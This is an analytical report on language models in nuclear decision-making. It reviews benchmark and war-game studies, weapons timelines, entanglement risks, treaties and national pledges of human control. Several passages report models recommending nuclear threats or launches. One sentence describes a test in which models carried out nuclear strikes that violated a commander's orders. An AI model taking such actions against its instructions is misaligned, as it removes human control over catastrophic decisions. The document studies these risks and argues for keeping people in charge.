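In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked models single questions instead of running long games. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control, stopping other countries from getting nuclear weapons, and deciding whether to build them. The researchers varied the country the model was advising and added sentences that raised the pressure, which produced 9,514 prompts. They gave each prompt to each of eight models five times, for a total of 380,560 responses.

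In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, or the threat or use of either conventional or nuclear force. The share of answers recommending a nuclear option ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended a threat. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude never did.

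The two studies' headline figures conflict less than they appear to, because small risks add up over a long game. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, with two players choosing each time. If each choice carried a 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, somebody would use a nuclear weapon in about 47 per cent of games, which is half of Payne's 95 per cent. The broad definition of "use" probably explains some of the remaining gap, and the rules and scenarios may well explain more.

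Jensen and colleagues also found that models often answered the same prompt differently from run to run. All five runs gave the same answer on only 43 per cent of escalation prompts, ranging from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini. On 24 per cent of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

It is therefore risky to say that a model has a "tendency" to escalate. Jensen and colleagues accept a tendency only if it persists when something irrelevant changes, such as the order of the options or the number of times someone has asked. Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of recommending a nuclear threat in a certain crisis. A researcher who asks once will probably not see that recommendation, and one who asks five times still has a 33 per cent chance of never seeing it. Many runs would reveal the 20 per cent rate, but an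 official in a crisis might ask only once and could not predict from that rate which answer the model would give.

A model's average can hide how inconsistent its answers are. DeepSeek chose nuclear options more often than most models, but 78 per cent of those answers came from prompts on which it also gave a non-nuclear answer. More consistent models were not always more restrained. Gemini was the most consistent in escalation scenarios, and it recommended both "no escalation" and nuclear use more often than any other model.

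Some of the disagreement comes from the test's design. The researchers shuffled the options on every run and used a fairly high "temperature", the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. A lower temperature would probably have produced more consistent answers, but not necessarily better ones.

The models' choices also varied widely by country. They chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and about 10 per cent when advising the United States. This difference may reflect the countries' nuclear doctrines rather than bias. When advising China, for instance, some models cited its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

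The models' results on escalation did not predict their results on other subjects. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis but refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the seven other models.

### Japanese prompts and cooler settings

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models a single decision at the end of a fictional contest over a resource called "oranium". Each model advised Alpha, a country that had already prepared its nuclear weapons. The rival had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate, so launching was always the safest way to win. Touchent told the models to win and did not mention civilians or ethics in the prompt. Touchent ran every combination of model, language and scenario 30 times.

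The table gives launch rates, in per cent, for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Alpha's position | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Losing badly | 97 | 90 |
| Level with its rival | 93 | 17 |
| Winning easily | 40 | 0 |

Two other Claude models also launched less often in Japanese, and Gemini Pro 3.1's launch rate fell from 53 to 13 per cent when Alpha was winning easily. The other five models launched in most runs whatever the language. Other languages did not reliably reduce launches. Gemini Pro 3.1 launched every time in French, even when Alpha was winning easily.

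A further test, in which Alpha was winning easily, separated the language of the prompt from the language of the reasoning. Given the same English prompt, Claude Sonnet launched in 93 per cent of runs when instructed to reason in English and in 37 per cent when instructed to reason in Japanese. Its Japanese reasoning often mentioned civilian deaths without any cue from the prompt. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about the atomic bombings has influenced the models, which is possible but hard to check. A Claude model also translated the prompts, so the translation may have contributed to the main result.

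Claude Sonnet launched in 40 per cent of English runs in this scenario when it had no instruction about how to reason, and in 93 per cent when it was told to do all its analysis in English. This apparently neutral instruction changed the launch rate about as much as switching the reasoning to Japanese did.

If behaviour is this easy to change, users may be able to improve it. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) tried this with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, in a simplified version of Rivera and colleagues' game. They scored each action, with up to 60 points for a nuclear attack, and ran each version ten times.

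| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Short summary of research on escalation | Under 1 point lower | 8% |
| Instruction to weigh goals against risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to consider de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

The unmodified model carried out about six nuclear attacks across all ten runs. It carried out none when instructed to consider de-escalation. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, because officials will use them anyway and simple precautions help.

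The precautions are easy to take and worthwhile, but the evidence does not fully support the conclusion. The study tested one small model and did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a lower score could reflect better judgement or only obedience to the prompt. An aggressive instruction might raise the score just as effectively.

GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 experiments. It recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of answers to the benchmark's escalation questions, reached the tactical level in 64 per cent of its appearances in the tournament, and launched in at least 93 per cent of runs in every version of the oranium contest. These percentages measure different things, but they vary too widely for any single figure to describe how readily GPT-5.2 chooses nuclear use.

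### Do automated threats frighten people?

Automation could also affect a crisis by changing what each side expects the other to do. Schelling compared nuclear bargaining to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. A leader who handed the launch decision to a computer might gain the same advantage, because the computer would carry out even a suicidal threat.

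In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested this idea in three surveys of British people. Respondents read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that President Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. They then read a stronger warning, in which Putin threatened to respond with at least one nuclear weapon. In the "non-automated" version, Putin kept control of the decision. In the "automated" version, an AI system would launch as soon as Russian sensors detected a NATO attack. British and American intelligence had confirmed that this system was switched on.

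The table shows how answers to the automated threat differed from answers to the non-automated one.

| Sample | Perceived chance of nuclear use | Support for defying the threat | Perceived chance of an accidental launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, 2023 | 12.3 points higher | Lower | Over 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
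| 117 members of Parliament (MPs), 2024 | No significant difference | About 9 points lower | No significant difference |

The first of the three surveys had the strongest wording, because only it included a sentence stating that a computer would make the final decision in place of Putin.

The MPs' answers are the most relevant to policy and the hardest to explain. They put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent in both versions, yet fewer of them were willing to defy the threat when it was automated. If they had considered only the probability and the likely damage, their choices should not have differed. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs felt less sure of their estimates because nobody can bargain with a computer, or that they thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. The surveys did not test either explanation.

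To the public, at least, making the threat explicit mattered more than automating it. In the first survey, 35 per cent thought nuclear use likely after Putin's vague warning, compared with 56 per cent after an explicit nuclear threat, whether automated or not. A leader could therefore get much of the benefit of an automated threat without giving up control.

Survey respondents were also told as a fact that the system was on, but a real government would have to prove this to its enemy. The uncertainty about Russia's Perimeter suggests that this would be difficult.

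### From games to real decisions

None of these experiments had real stakes, which is also a problem in war games with human players. Schwartz and Horowitz cite war games with officers, officials and academics in which 11 to 21 per cent of groups that could hack the enemy's nuclear command system chose a nuclear attack in one scenario. Payne's experiment, the benchmark and the oranium contest had no human players for comparison, so it is not known whether people would have been more restrained than the models under the same rules.

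Presenting the decision as a game also affects which models will answer. Touchent chose a board game because several models refused to respond when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. Refusal may therefore be the realistic result for an ordinary chatbot, although a version adapted for military customers might not refuse.

Fixed lists of options leave out much of what diplomats do. Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of their questions with "None of the above" added to the choices. Models chose it in 12 of 64 answers on escalation and 14 of 24 on arms control. All 14 of those arms control answers proposed cooperating under certain conditions. The original list offered only "cooperate" and "do not cooperate", so it probably made the models look more hostile to arms control than they were. The escalation results seem less affected.

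No military is publicly known to let a language model decide whether to use nuclear weapons. A model is more likely to influence the advice leaders receive, but these experiments measured only what models recommend, not whether officials would follow that advice.

The models are also out of date. Payne's paper, dated 17 February 2026, used Claude Sonnet 4, but Touchent was already testing Claude Sonnet 4.6 less than two weeks later. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models than any in these studies, so the exact percentages may no longer hold. More capable models are not necessarily safer. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 test of 12 models, including some built for extended reasoning. Better reasoning did not prevent catastrophic choices, and the test recorded nuclear strikes that violated a commander's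 orders.

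## How these systems could turn a crisis into a war

In the experiments, a language model chose an action and the rules of the game determined the result. In a real crisis, the result would also depend on which weapon had been launched, how soon it would arrive and whether anyone could still stop it. The table compares the main weapons on these points. "None" in the AI column means there is no public evidence of AI.

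| System | Travel time | Warning | Payload | Recall | Last human decision | Evidence of AI | Effect on retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avangard | About 25 min to the US | About 20 min by satellite, a few by radar | Nuclear | None known | Launch | None | Protects Russia's |
| Oreshnik | 15 min in its first strike | Most of the flight, plus any notice | Either | None known | Launch | None | Little |
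| DF-17 | Roughly 10 to 15 min | Most of the flight by satellite, a few min by radar | Conventional | None known | Launch | None, only simulations of other gliders | Threatens bases more than US nuclear forces |
| DF-27 | Under 30 min to Alaska or Hawaii | Most of the flight by satellite | Conventional, possibly nuclear | None known | Launch | None | Little, but easy to misread |
| Orbital weapon | 20 to 60 min, depending on route | Minutes if disguised as a satellite | Unknown | Possible until it leaves orbit | Launch, or the order to leave orbit | None | Protects, but could threaten command sites |
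| Dark Eagle | About 20 min | Depends on the target's satellites, a few min by radar | Conventional | None known | Launch | None | Threatens, mainly command sites |
| B-21 | Over 9 hours to Moscow | Minutes if stealth works, hours if announced | Either | Yes, until it releases a weapon | Weapon release | None, only press inference | Both |
| Poseidon | 2 to 8 days | None, or days if the US Navy hears it | Nuclear | Not known | Release from the submarine | None, though it needs autonomy | Protects Russia's |

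A slower weapon can be more dangerous in a crisis than a faster one. Avangard crosses the Arctic in less than half an hour, but Russia has it mainly as insurance against future missile defences. Dark Eagle carries no nuclear warhead and has a much shorter range, yet it could give China a reason to fire first.

### A glider and a torpedo

Under the threshold rule, a leader strikes first when the estimated chance of an enemy attack exceeds F/S, where F is the loss from striking first and S is the loss from being struck. Dark Eagle and Poseidon move this threshold in opposite directions.

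Destroying a country's command sites takes far fewer weapons than destroying its missiles. In *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems*, Wright and Fetter (2026) list the highest-priority targets in an attack on the American leadership: the White House, the Pentagon, two air bases and an underground command centre. Five nuclear warheads might be enough to destroy them, or ten to allow for failures. China's equivalent sites are secret, and conventional gliders could destroy only the less protected ones. The threat to them would still raise China's S.

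Poseidon mostly raises America's F. After a successful American first strike, Russia would have few other weapons left, so a handful of torpedoes would add a lot to the damage, much more than they would if Russia struck first with its whole arsenal. The numbers below are invented to show the direction of each effect.

| Leader | F | S | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, before Dark Eagle | 80 | 100 | 0.80 |
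| China, with its command sites in range | 80 | 130 | 0.62 |
| United States, before Poseidon | 80 | 100 | 0.80 |
| United States, facing Poseidon | 95 | 105 | 0.90 |

Even if Poseidon added 15 to both figures for American losses, the threshold would rise slightly, to 0.83. China could undo some of Dark Eagle's effect by moving its commanders around or by authorising them in advance to retaliate, though the second option would make an unauthorised launch more likely.

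### Less time to decide

Wright and Fetter give a timeline of the American warning process for a ballistic missile that lands 30 minutes after launch. Satellites detect the rocket after about a minute. Officers have reported how confident they are in the warning by minute four, and the president and advisers are on a call by minute nine. Radar confirms the attack at about ten minutes, which leaves the president roughly seven minutes to weigh the options.

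A warhead launched into a very low orbit could reach its target in 20 minutes. Radar would not confirm it until minute 15, and nobody could predict its target until its booster pushed it out of orbit, about two minutes before the explosion. The time to move the president to safety or choose a response would fall from about 20 minutes to 10.

Low-flying weapons also make it harder to dismiss a false alarm. Stanislav Petrov rejected a satellite warning in 1983 partly because Soviet radars had not confirmed it. Suppose an officer thinks an alarm is 50 per cent likely to be real, and radar should by now have detected 95 per cent of real ballistic attacks. If the radar shows nothing, the chance that the alarm is real falls to about 5 per cent. But if a real attack would consist of gliders still below the radar's horizon, an empty screen is no evidence against it, and the chance stays at 50 per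 cent.

Sceptics reply that ballistic missiles already arrive in minutes. Wright and Fetter calculate that an ordinary missile on a depressed trajectory could fly from the nearest Russian missile field to Washington in 21 minutes. An orbital weapon would arrive two and a half minutes sooner but carry more than a third less payload. Current American doctrine also requires both satellites and radar to detect an attack before the president can launch silo missiles on warning. Late radar detection would therefore delay an American launch rather than make a hasty one more likely.

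This answer works well for weapons that are recognisable as weapons, but a country could also put a warhead on a satellite rocket and launch it from a civilian space centre. From a 120 km orbit, the warhead could hit a target below its path a minute and a half after firing its booster. The plan has serious drawbacks, since countries normally announce space launches at least two days ahead and one rocket can carry only a few warheads. Wright and Fetter think a government would consider this plan only if it already expected a nuclear attack. They also warn that fear of such a weapon could lead countries to shorten their decision times in a crisis, which would be dangerous even if nobody used the weapon.

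### Mistaking the warhead or the target

*Is It a Nuke?* (Acton 2020) argues that warhead ambiguity is more dangerous in the hours or weeks before launch than during flight, the stage that most of the debate concerns. Once a missile is in flight, a leader who misidentifies it can do little except wait or retaliate. Before launch, the leader has time to issue threats, raise the alert level or attack the missile on its launcher, and is more likely to take one of these smaller steps.

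The United States has both overlooked nuclear warheads and wrongly suspected their presence. In 1962, American intelligence detected Soviet coastal cruise missiles in Cuba and wrongly judged them to be conventional. The Soviet Union had shipped about 80 of them with nuclear warheads, so American planners badly underestimated what troops invading the island would face. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, Washington wrongly believed that Soviet nuclear warheads were on their way to Egypt. This belief helped set off an American nuclear alert, which may have prompted the Soviet Union to begin one of its own.

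Even a country that wants to make clear that its bombers are not carrying nuclear weapons will find it difficult. In 2017 the United States flew B-1 bombers, which can no longer carry nuclear weapons, near North Korea as a conventional show of force. North Korea still called one of the flights a "nuclear bomb dropping drill".

Uncertainty about the target adds to the problem. A glider aimed at an airfield may appear to be heading for a command bunker a few hundred kilometres further on.

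Optimists answer that a government has no good reason to retaliate at once against a small attack, even one it believes is nuclear, because its own deterrent would survive. The record supports them. Russia has fired many missiles at Ukraine that can carry nuclear warheads, and nobody is known to have mistaken one in flight for a nuclear attack. Russia also notified Washington before the first Oreshnik strike. Acton finds only one probable case of such confusion after launch, at Hiroshima in 1945, when the Japanese presumably mistook a nuclear-armed bomber for a conventional one.

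Pessimists reply that a small strike can look like the start of a large one. The stronger argument comes from 1973, when a false belief about warheads in transit was enough to move nuclear forces, though both sides stopped well short of using them.

### When nuclear and conventional forces mix

Entanglement could lead to escalation even if neither side misidentifies an incoming warhead. Acton, Li and Zhao (2018) describe how in *Reducing the Risks From Nuclear Entanglement*. One country attacks a radar, satellite or communications link because it helps the enemy fight a conventional war. The enemy also relies on it for nuclear warning or command, and cannot tell which use the attacker meant to disrupt. The enemy may then disperse its mobile missiles or put bombers on alert, and the attacker may take this as preparation for nuclear war.

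Russia and China worry about losing their ability to retaliate. Russia might respond with a few nuclear strikes to frighten the United States into stopping. China has promised not to use nuclear weapons first, but the United States could still misread the dispersal of Chinese missiles.

The United States has less reason to fear being disarmed. But it plans to limit the damage of a nuclear war by destroying enemy missiles before they launch, which requires good sensors and communications. If it began to lose those sensors and communications in a conventional war, officials might feel they had to act while they still could. Acton and colleagues call this the "damage-limitation window".

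Hypersonic gliders would give American commanders a new reason to attack Russian and Chinese early-warning satellites. Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, points out that these satellites are probably the best existing means of detecting a glider's launch. Satellites once used only to detect nuclear attack would therefore also help defend against a conventional weapon like Dark Eagle.

Ukraine has twice attacked sites in the system that warns Moscow of nuclear attack. On 22 May 2024, its drones hit a site at Armavir, in southern Russia, and damaged at least one of two large radars. A second attack, at Orsk, left signs of fire but no visible damage to the radar, according to *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars* (Liang, 2024).

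Ukrainian sources said the radars monitored Ukraine's forces and weapons. In *The United States Should Not Further Loosen Its Prohibition* (2024), Acton accepts that Armavir could detect some ballistic missiles flying towards Crimea, but says it covered only a small part of the war zone. Orsk was too far away to be useful. Washington complained to Kyiv, and Russian Deputy Foreign Minister Ryabkov threatened an "asymmetrical response". No response specific to the radars is publicly known.

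On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian bombers with 117 small drones. It had smuggled the drones into Russia and trucked them close to five air bases in containers with roofs that opened by remote control. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) confirms that 12 were destroyed, including seven Tu-95MS bombers, which can carry nuclear weapons. Those seven were about 13 per cent of the 52 Tu-95MS bombers that the Federation of American Scientists estimated were in service, though *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* (Liang, 2025) describes that estimate as uncertain.

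AI played a smaller part than many headlines suggested. The drones used ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot popular with hobbyists, which can follow a stored route without AI. Janes infers from footage of the control screens that pilots, perhaps in Ukraine, probably steered the drones onto their targets over the mobile phone network. Ukraine's security service says that some drones lost their signal and continued "using artificial intelligence" along a planned route, then exploded when they reached a designated target. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) cites reports that Ukraine had used old aircraft in museums to train software to find the aircraft's weak spots. This would count as AI, but it is not known how many drones depended on it. People seem to have chosen the targets in advance, even for the drones that lost their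 signal.

Putin told President Trump that he would have to respond. Trump told Putin that Washington had not known of the plan, according to a Kremlin aide quoted in Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Trump warns Putin will seek revenge for Ukrainian drone strikes* (2025). Novaya Gazeta Europe's *US says Russian retaliation for Operation Spider’s Web yet to come* (2025) reports that a week after the attack, American officials still expected the main retaliation to come. Russia kept bombing Ukrainian cities, so outsiders cannot easily tell which strikes were revenge and which would have happened anyway. No public evidence shows that Russia raised its nuclear alert level.

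These cases are the best evidence against the entanglement argument. Russia's doctrine allows it to use nuclear weapons after a conventional attack on its nuclear command system. Yet Russia did not use them after it lost part of its warning system and then an eighth of one bomber type.

Acton did not expect an immediate nuclear response to the radar attacks and thought one would be disproportionate. Russia's other warning sensors limited the damage. He worried that Moscow might fear further attacks, or suspect that Washington had ordered them, and respond with nuclear threats or a higher alert. That suspicion would have been far stronger if American missiles had hit Armavir, because the radar there exists to detect an American attack. The United States, too, warned in its 2018 nuclear policy review that it might use nuclear weapons if an enemy attacked its warning or command systems.

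### Machines answering machines

Automated systems can also escalate by reacting to each other. Suppose software on each side recommends a response 20 per cent stronger than the enemy's last move, and commanders accept it. After ten responses, the latest is about six times as strong as the first move. If each response is 20 per cent weaker instead, the latest is about a tenth as strong as the first move. People can get into the same spiral, but software could go through the ten responses in minutes, before anyone noticed the pattern.

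No case of automated military systems escalating a crisis by reacting to each other is publicly known, so works such as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) use the stock market as an example. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by about 9 per cent, much of it within minutes, as trading programs responded to each other's sales. Prices began to recover after an exchange's computers automatically paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds.

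The comparison is limited because a program can sell shares in a fraction of a second, but loading bombers or moving missile launchers takes hours, and people have to give the orders. No country is publicly known to have connected software of this kind to a nuclear launch, and *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) notes that very few scholars want to automate nuclear use. Faster information might even calm a crisis. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that leaders with a nearly live picture of enemy forces would have less reason to assume the worst.

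But the spiral could start well below the nuclear level, with drones, jammers, cyber tools and missile defences. Horowitz and colleagues argue that a leader who feared losing a fast conventional war might then escalate to nuclear weapons. Requiring human approval for each step may not prevent this. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, warns that menus of options generated by algorithms may leave out creative solutions. In Payne's simulated crises, language models also mistook accidents for deliberate aggression.

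The exchange could pause trading for buyers and sellers at once, but nobody has the authority to make both sides in a war pause.

### Seventeen minutes over Taiwan

The following scenario combines the four dangers. China has attacked Taiwan, the United States has joined the war, and conventional DF-26 missiles have hit Guam. An American commander wants to destroy the launchers before they fire again. The launchers are near a base 600 km inland, 2,500 km from a Dark Eagle battery. The battery's gliders average 2.5 km/s, so they take about 17 minutes to arrive.

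| Time | Event | Assumption | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour before launch | The commander proposes firing two gliders at the launchers | American analysts believe the missiles there are conventional | The commander or the president could choose another target |
| Launch | The gliders' rockets take off | Washington does not warn Beijing | Nobody, since no recall is known |
| 1.5 min | A Chinese satellite detects the rockets | It detects them as fast as intercontinental missiles | Nobody yet |
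| 4 min | Software rates the launch 70 per cent likely to be the start of an attack on China's nuclear forces | China uses such software, which no public evidence shows | Warning officers could examine the data and reject the rating |
| 10 min | A coastal radar detects two gliders | It detects them 400 km away, and nobody is jamming it | Officers could report that two weapons cannot disarm China |
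| 12 min | The leader hears the options | China has adopted launch on warning for the crisis and has armed missiles ready | The leader could wait |
| 17 min | Conventional warheads explode and destroy some nuclear missiles | The base holds both kinds | Both governments could halt further strikes and talk |
| 3 hours | China disperses its mobile missiles, and American software labels this as preparation for a nuclear attack | Analysts cannot tell the two versions apart | Analysts could look for other evidence, and the president could wait |

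The timings for the Chinese satellite and command centre are Pentagon figures for intercontinental missiles, reported in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* (Korda, 2026). Acton thinks China is more likely to adopt launch on warning temporarily in a crisis than to maintain it every day. A base with both nuclear and conventional missiles is also plausible. China seems to keep most of its nuclear and conventional missile brigades apart, but Popular Science's *China’s ambiguous missile strategy is risky* describes a DF-26 brigade at Korla, in the far west, that appears to have both roles.

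At minute 12, the leader has five minutes left. The software's estimate of 70 per cent is below the threshold of 0.80 in the earlier table but above 0.62, so by that arithmetic the threat to command sites would turn a decision to wait into a decision to strike. A real leader would still have strong reasons to wait, because a disarming attack would hardly begin with two weapons and a Chinese nuclear launch would bring devastating American retaliation.

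Suppose people have an 80 per cent chance of stopping the sequence at each of the four opportunities up to minute 12. If their judgements are independent, the sequence gets past all four once in 625 times. But the Chinese officers at minutes 4 and 10 and the leader at minute 12 may all rely on the same software. If one bad assessment can mislead all three, they amount to a single safeguard, and the sequence gets through once in 25 times.

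Most likely, the leader waits and the gliders explode without a nuclear blast. The crisis then moves more slowly but remains dangerous. China has lost nuclear weapons to a conventional attack. In Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*, Acton calls this extremely escalatory from a Chinese perspective. Beijing has to decide whether the Americans meant to destroy the weapons, and Washington has to work out why Chinese missiles are leaving their bases. Both have hours to do this, but they also have more ways to provoke each other.

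China could lower this risk by separating its nuclear DF-26s from the conventional ones. It may not want to, because fear of hitting nuclear missiles could deter the United States from attacking either kind. The Diplomat (2020) describes the ambiguity as an intended feature of the DF-26.

### The sceptical case

The sceptics have good reason to doubt that these weapons could disarm a major nuclear power. The most worrying estimate, in *The Counter-Silo Capabilities of Conventional Prompt Strike Weapons* (2025), is that American conventional gliders could destroy missiles in silos about as well as nuclear ballistic missiles can, if they achieve their intended accuracy. The Army and Navy plan to buy about 272 missiles, but at present the United States has one battery of eight. According to Korda, China's new fields can hold up to 320 silo-based missiles, and China is expected to have about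 50 other modernised silos. If all 272 American missiles were ready, within range and 80 per cent effective, they would destroy about 218 silos and leave about 150. China would also have its mobile launchers and submarines.

The Congressional Research Service reports a broader objection that nuclear gliders add nothing new, because countries with ballistic missiles have long been able to attack American territory, and that conventional gliders do not threaten the country's existence. An essay in War on the Rocks calls hypersonic missiles expensive niche weapons that nobody is likely to use in large numbers. In *Speeding Toward Instability?*, Montgomery and Yoshihara conclude that the missiles are unlikely to upset the balance between the United States and China in the way critics fear. Even Trinkunas and Lin (2026), who think emerging technologies encourage pre-emptive attacks, accept that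 rivals may use the same technologies to restore the balance, though they do not yet see how.

These arguments give more reason to doubt a planned first strike than a mistake in a war that has already begun. The Taiwan scenario, for example, involves only two gliders and a leader who misunderstands them. But sceptics can also point to a long record of nuclear restraint. Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces in 1973, when Israel was widely believed to have nuclear weapons. Argentina seized British territory in 1982, and Pakistani troops crossed into Indian-held Kashmir in 1999. Ukraine has attacked Russia's warning radars and bombers and, in August 2024, invaded its Kursk region. None of these attacks led to nuclear use.

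Six attacks without nuclear use are too few to be very reassuring. They are statistically compatible with a risk of nuclear use of up to about 39 per cent in each attack. The real risk was surely much lower, because none of the attackers could have destroyed the other side's nuclear forces and the leaders had hours or days to respond. A Chinese leader at war with the United States might not be sure that the United States could not destroy China's nuclear forces, or that there would be that much time to respond.

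## Treaties, pledges and national rules

No treaty now limits how many of these weapons the United States, China or Russia may build. New START, the last treaty that covered any of them, expired in February 2026. Some older agreements still apply to particular launches and places. Governments have promised that people will control nuclear weapons, but those promises mostly concern the final order to use them, not the steps leading to it.

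### What New START covered

The United States and Russia signed New START in 2010. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers. Each bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry. Each side could make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year, and the two exchanged data on where their missiles and bombers were.

Inspections under the treaty stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 but said it would keep to the limits. Most verification had therefore ended before the treaty expired.

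Russia accepted that Avangard counted under the treaty because the SS-19 rocket that carries it was already on the treaty's list. The treaty defined a ballistic missile as one that follows a ballistic path for most of its flight, which a glider does not. Russia showed Avangard to American inspectors in November 2019, and each one counted as one missile and one warhead toward Russia's limits.

Poseidon fit none of the treaty's categories, which were land-based missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers. If one country thought the other was developing a "new kind" of strategic weapon, it could raise the matter in a joint commission, but the other did not have to count the weapon or stop work on it. Russia maintained that the treaty did not cover Poseidon. The torpedo was not on duty when the treaty expired, so the two governments never had to settle the question.

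The United States had also kept a loophole that left room for conventional gliders. During the negotiations, it said that it would not treat future long-range conventional weapons as new strategic arms if they fell outside the treaty's definitions.

Since the treaty expired, both countries have been free to add warheads to their existing missiles. Each of the roughly 400 American silo missiles carries one warhead but was designed for up to three, so the force could in principle take about 800 more. President Trump promised a "new era" of multilateral arms control, but Kimball wrote in September 2026 that the administration had not since engaged constructively with Russia or China.

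### What still applies

A 1988 agreement between Washington and Moscow requires each country to give at least 24 hours' notice before launching an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. It remained in force when New START ended because it is a separate agreement. It does not cover Russia's Oreshnik missile, whose range is too short. The INF Treaty, which ended in 2019, would have banned Oreshnik because it prohibited American and Russian ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km.

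Two Cold War treaties restrict where countries may put nuclear weapons. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans them from orbit, but when the Soviet Union developed its fractional orbital weapon, the United States accepted that a weapon which came down before completing an orbit did not break the rule. The Seabed Treaty of 1971 bans nuclear weapons fixed to the ocean floor outside coastal waters. American officials said at the time that this did not cover a submarine resting on the bottom, and Russia could make the same argument about Skif, the rumoured version of Poseidon that would wait on the seabed.

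| System | Binding limit | How outsiders learn about it |
|---|---|---|
| Avangard | None since February 2026 | Satellite images of silos, notice of test launches |
| Kinzhal and Zircon | None | Debris and interceptions in Ukraine |
| Oreshnik | None since 2019 | Satellite images of bases, debris, occasional notice |
| DF-17, DF-26 and DF-27 | None | Parades, American intelligence reports, satellite images |
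| Orbital glider | No nuclear weapons in orbit, with a disputed exception | Satellites detect the launch but not the payload |
| Dark Eagle | None | Budgets, auditors' and testers' reports |
| B-21 | None since February 2026 | Budgets, Air Force announcements, photographs of bases |
| Poseidon | None, except perhaps on the seabed | Sightings of its submarines, Russian statements |

Much of the reliable public information about the American weapons comes from agencies that report to Congress or the defence secretary. No treaty requires the United States to publish this information, and Congress could reduce how much is released. China and Russia publish nothing comparable.

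### Promises of human control

Nearly every nuclear-armed government that has spoken on the subject says that people will stay in charge of its weapons. The Arms Control Association has collected these statements, which are similarly worded but contain different commitments.

| Statement | Central words | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Warning, advice and targeting before the decision |
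| US law for fiscal year 2025 | AI should not compromise "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Everything that happens before the president decides |
| US national report, May 2026 | A human in the loop for "informing and executing the President's decisions" | How much of the informing a person has to do |
| Russian national report, 2026 | Human judgement has "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Which steps this covers and what "decisive" means |
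| Chinese white paper, November 2025 | People take "ultimate responsibility" and keep "all relevant weapons systems" under control | Which systems are relevant |

The two national reports went to the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The collection has no equivalent report from China. The Russian wording is an unofficial translation.

Suppose software classifies a satellite signal as an attack, drafts three responses, chooses the targets for each and recommends one. The president reads and approves the recommendation. This would satisfy the Biden–Xi statement, because a person made the decision. It would also satisfy the US law if people then carried out the order.

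Only the American report mentions "informing" the president, which ought to include warning and advice. The 2022 American version was arguably stricter. It promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions, which suggests a person at every important step. The 2026 version promises a human "in all cases", but one officer reading out a computer's assessment might be enough to meet it. Nobody has published an official explanation of the change, which may only be a matter of drafting.

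The Russian wording is loose enough to allow Perimeter, the Soviet-era retaliation system, as long as a crew still makes the final decision. In a December 2024 comment to the United Nations, Russia called human control "an important constraint" but opposed putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" and "explainability" into international agreements because they have no clear legal definition. That objection has some merit, but Russia has not offered a definition that would make its own promise easier to test.

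None of the four nuclear statements covers conventional strikes, although a conventional strike selected by AI on a DF-26 base could destroy nuclear weapons. The Chinese sentence might cover such strikes, because it refers to weapons in general.

The American law is only a statement of policy on what AI "should not" do. A Senate committee proposed a firmer rule in June 2026. According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the committee's draft defence bill would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The committee did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's separate proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting. It was uncertain whether even the narrower ban would pass Congress.

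### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have talked about military AI only intermittently. At their first meeting, in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls this a mismatch. The Biden–Xi statement followed that November. China raised AI again when Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, but nothing came of it, according to CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026).

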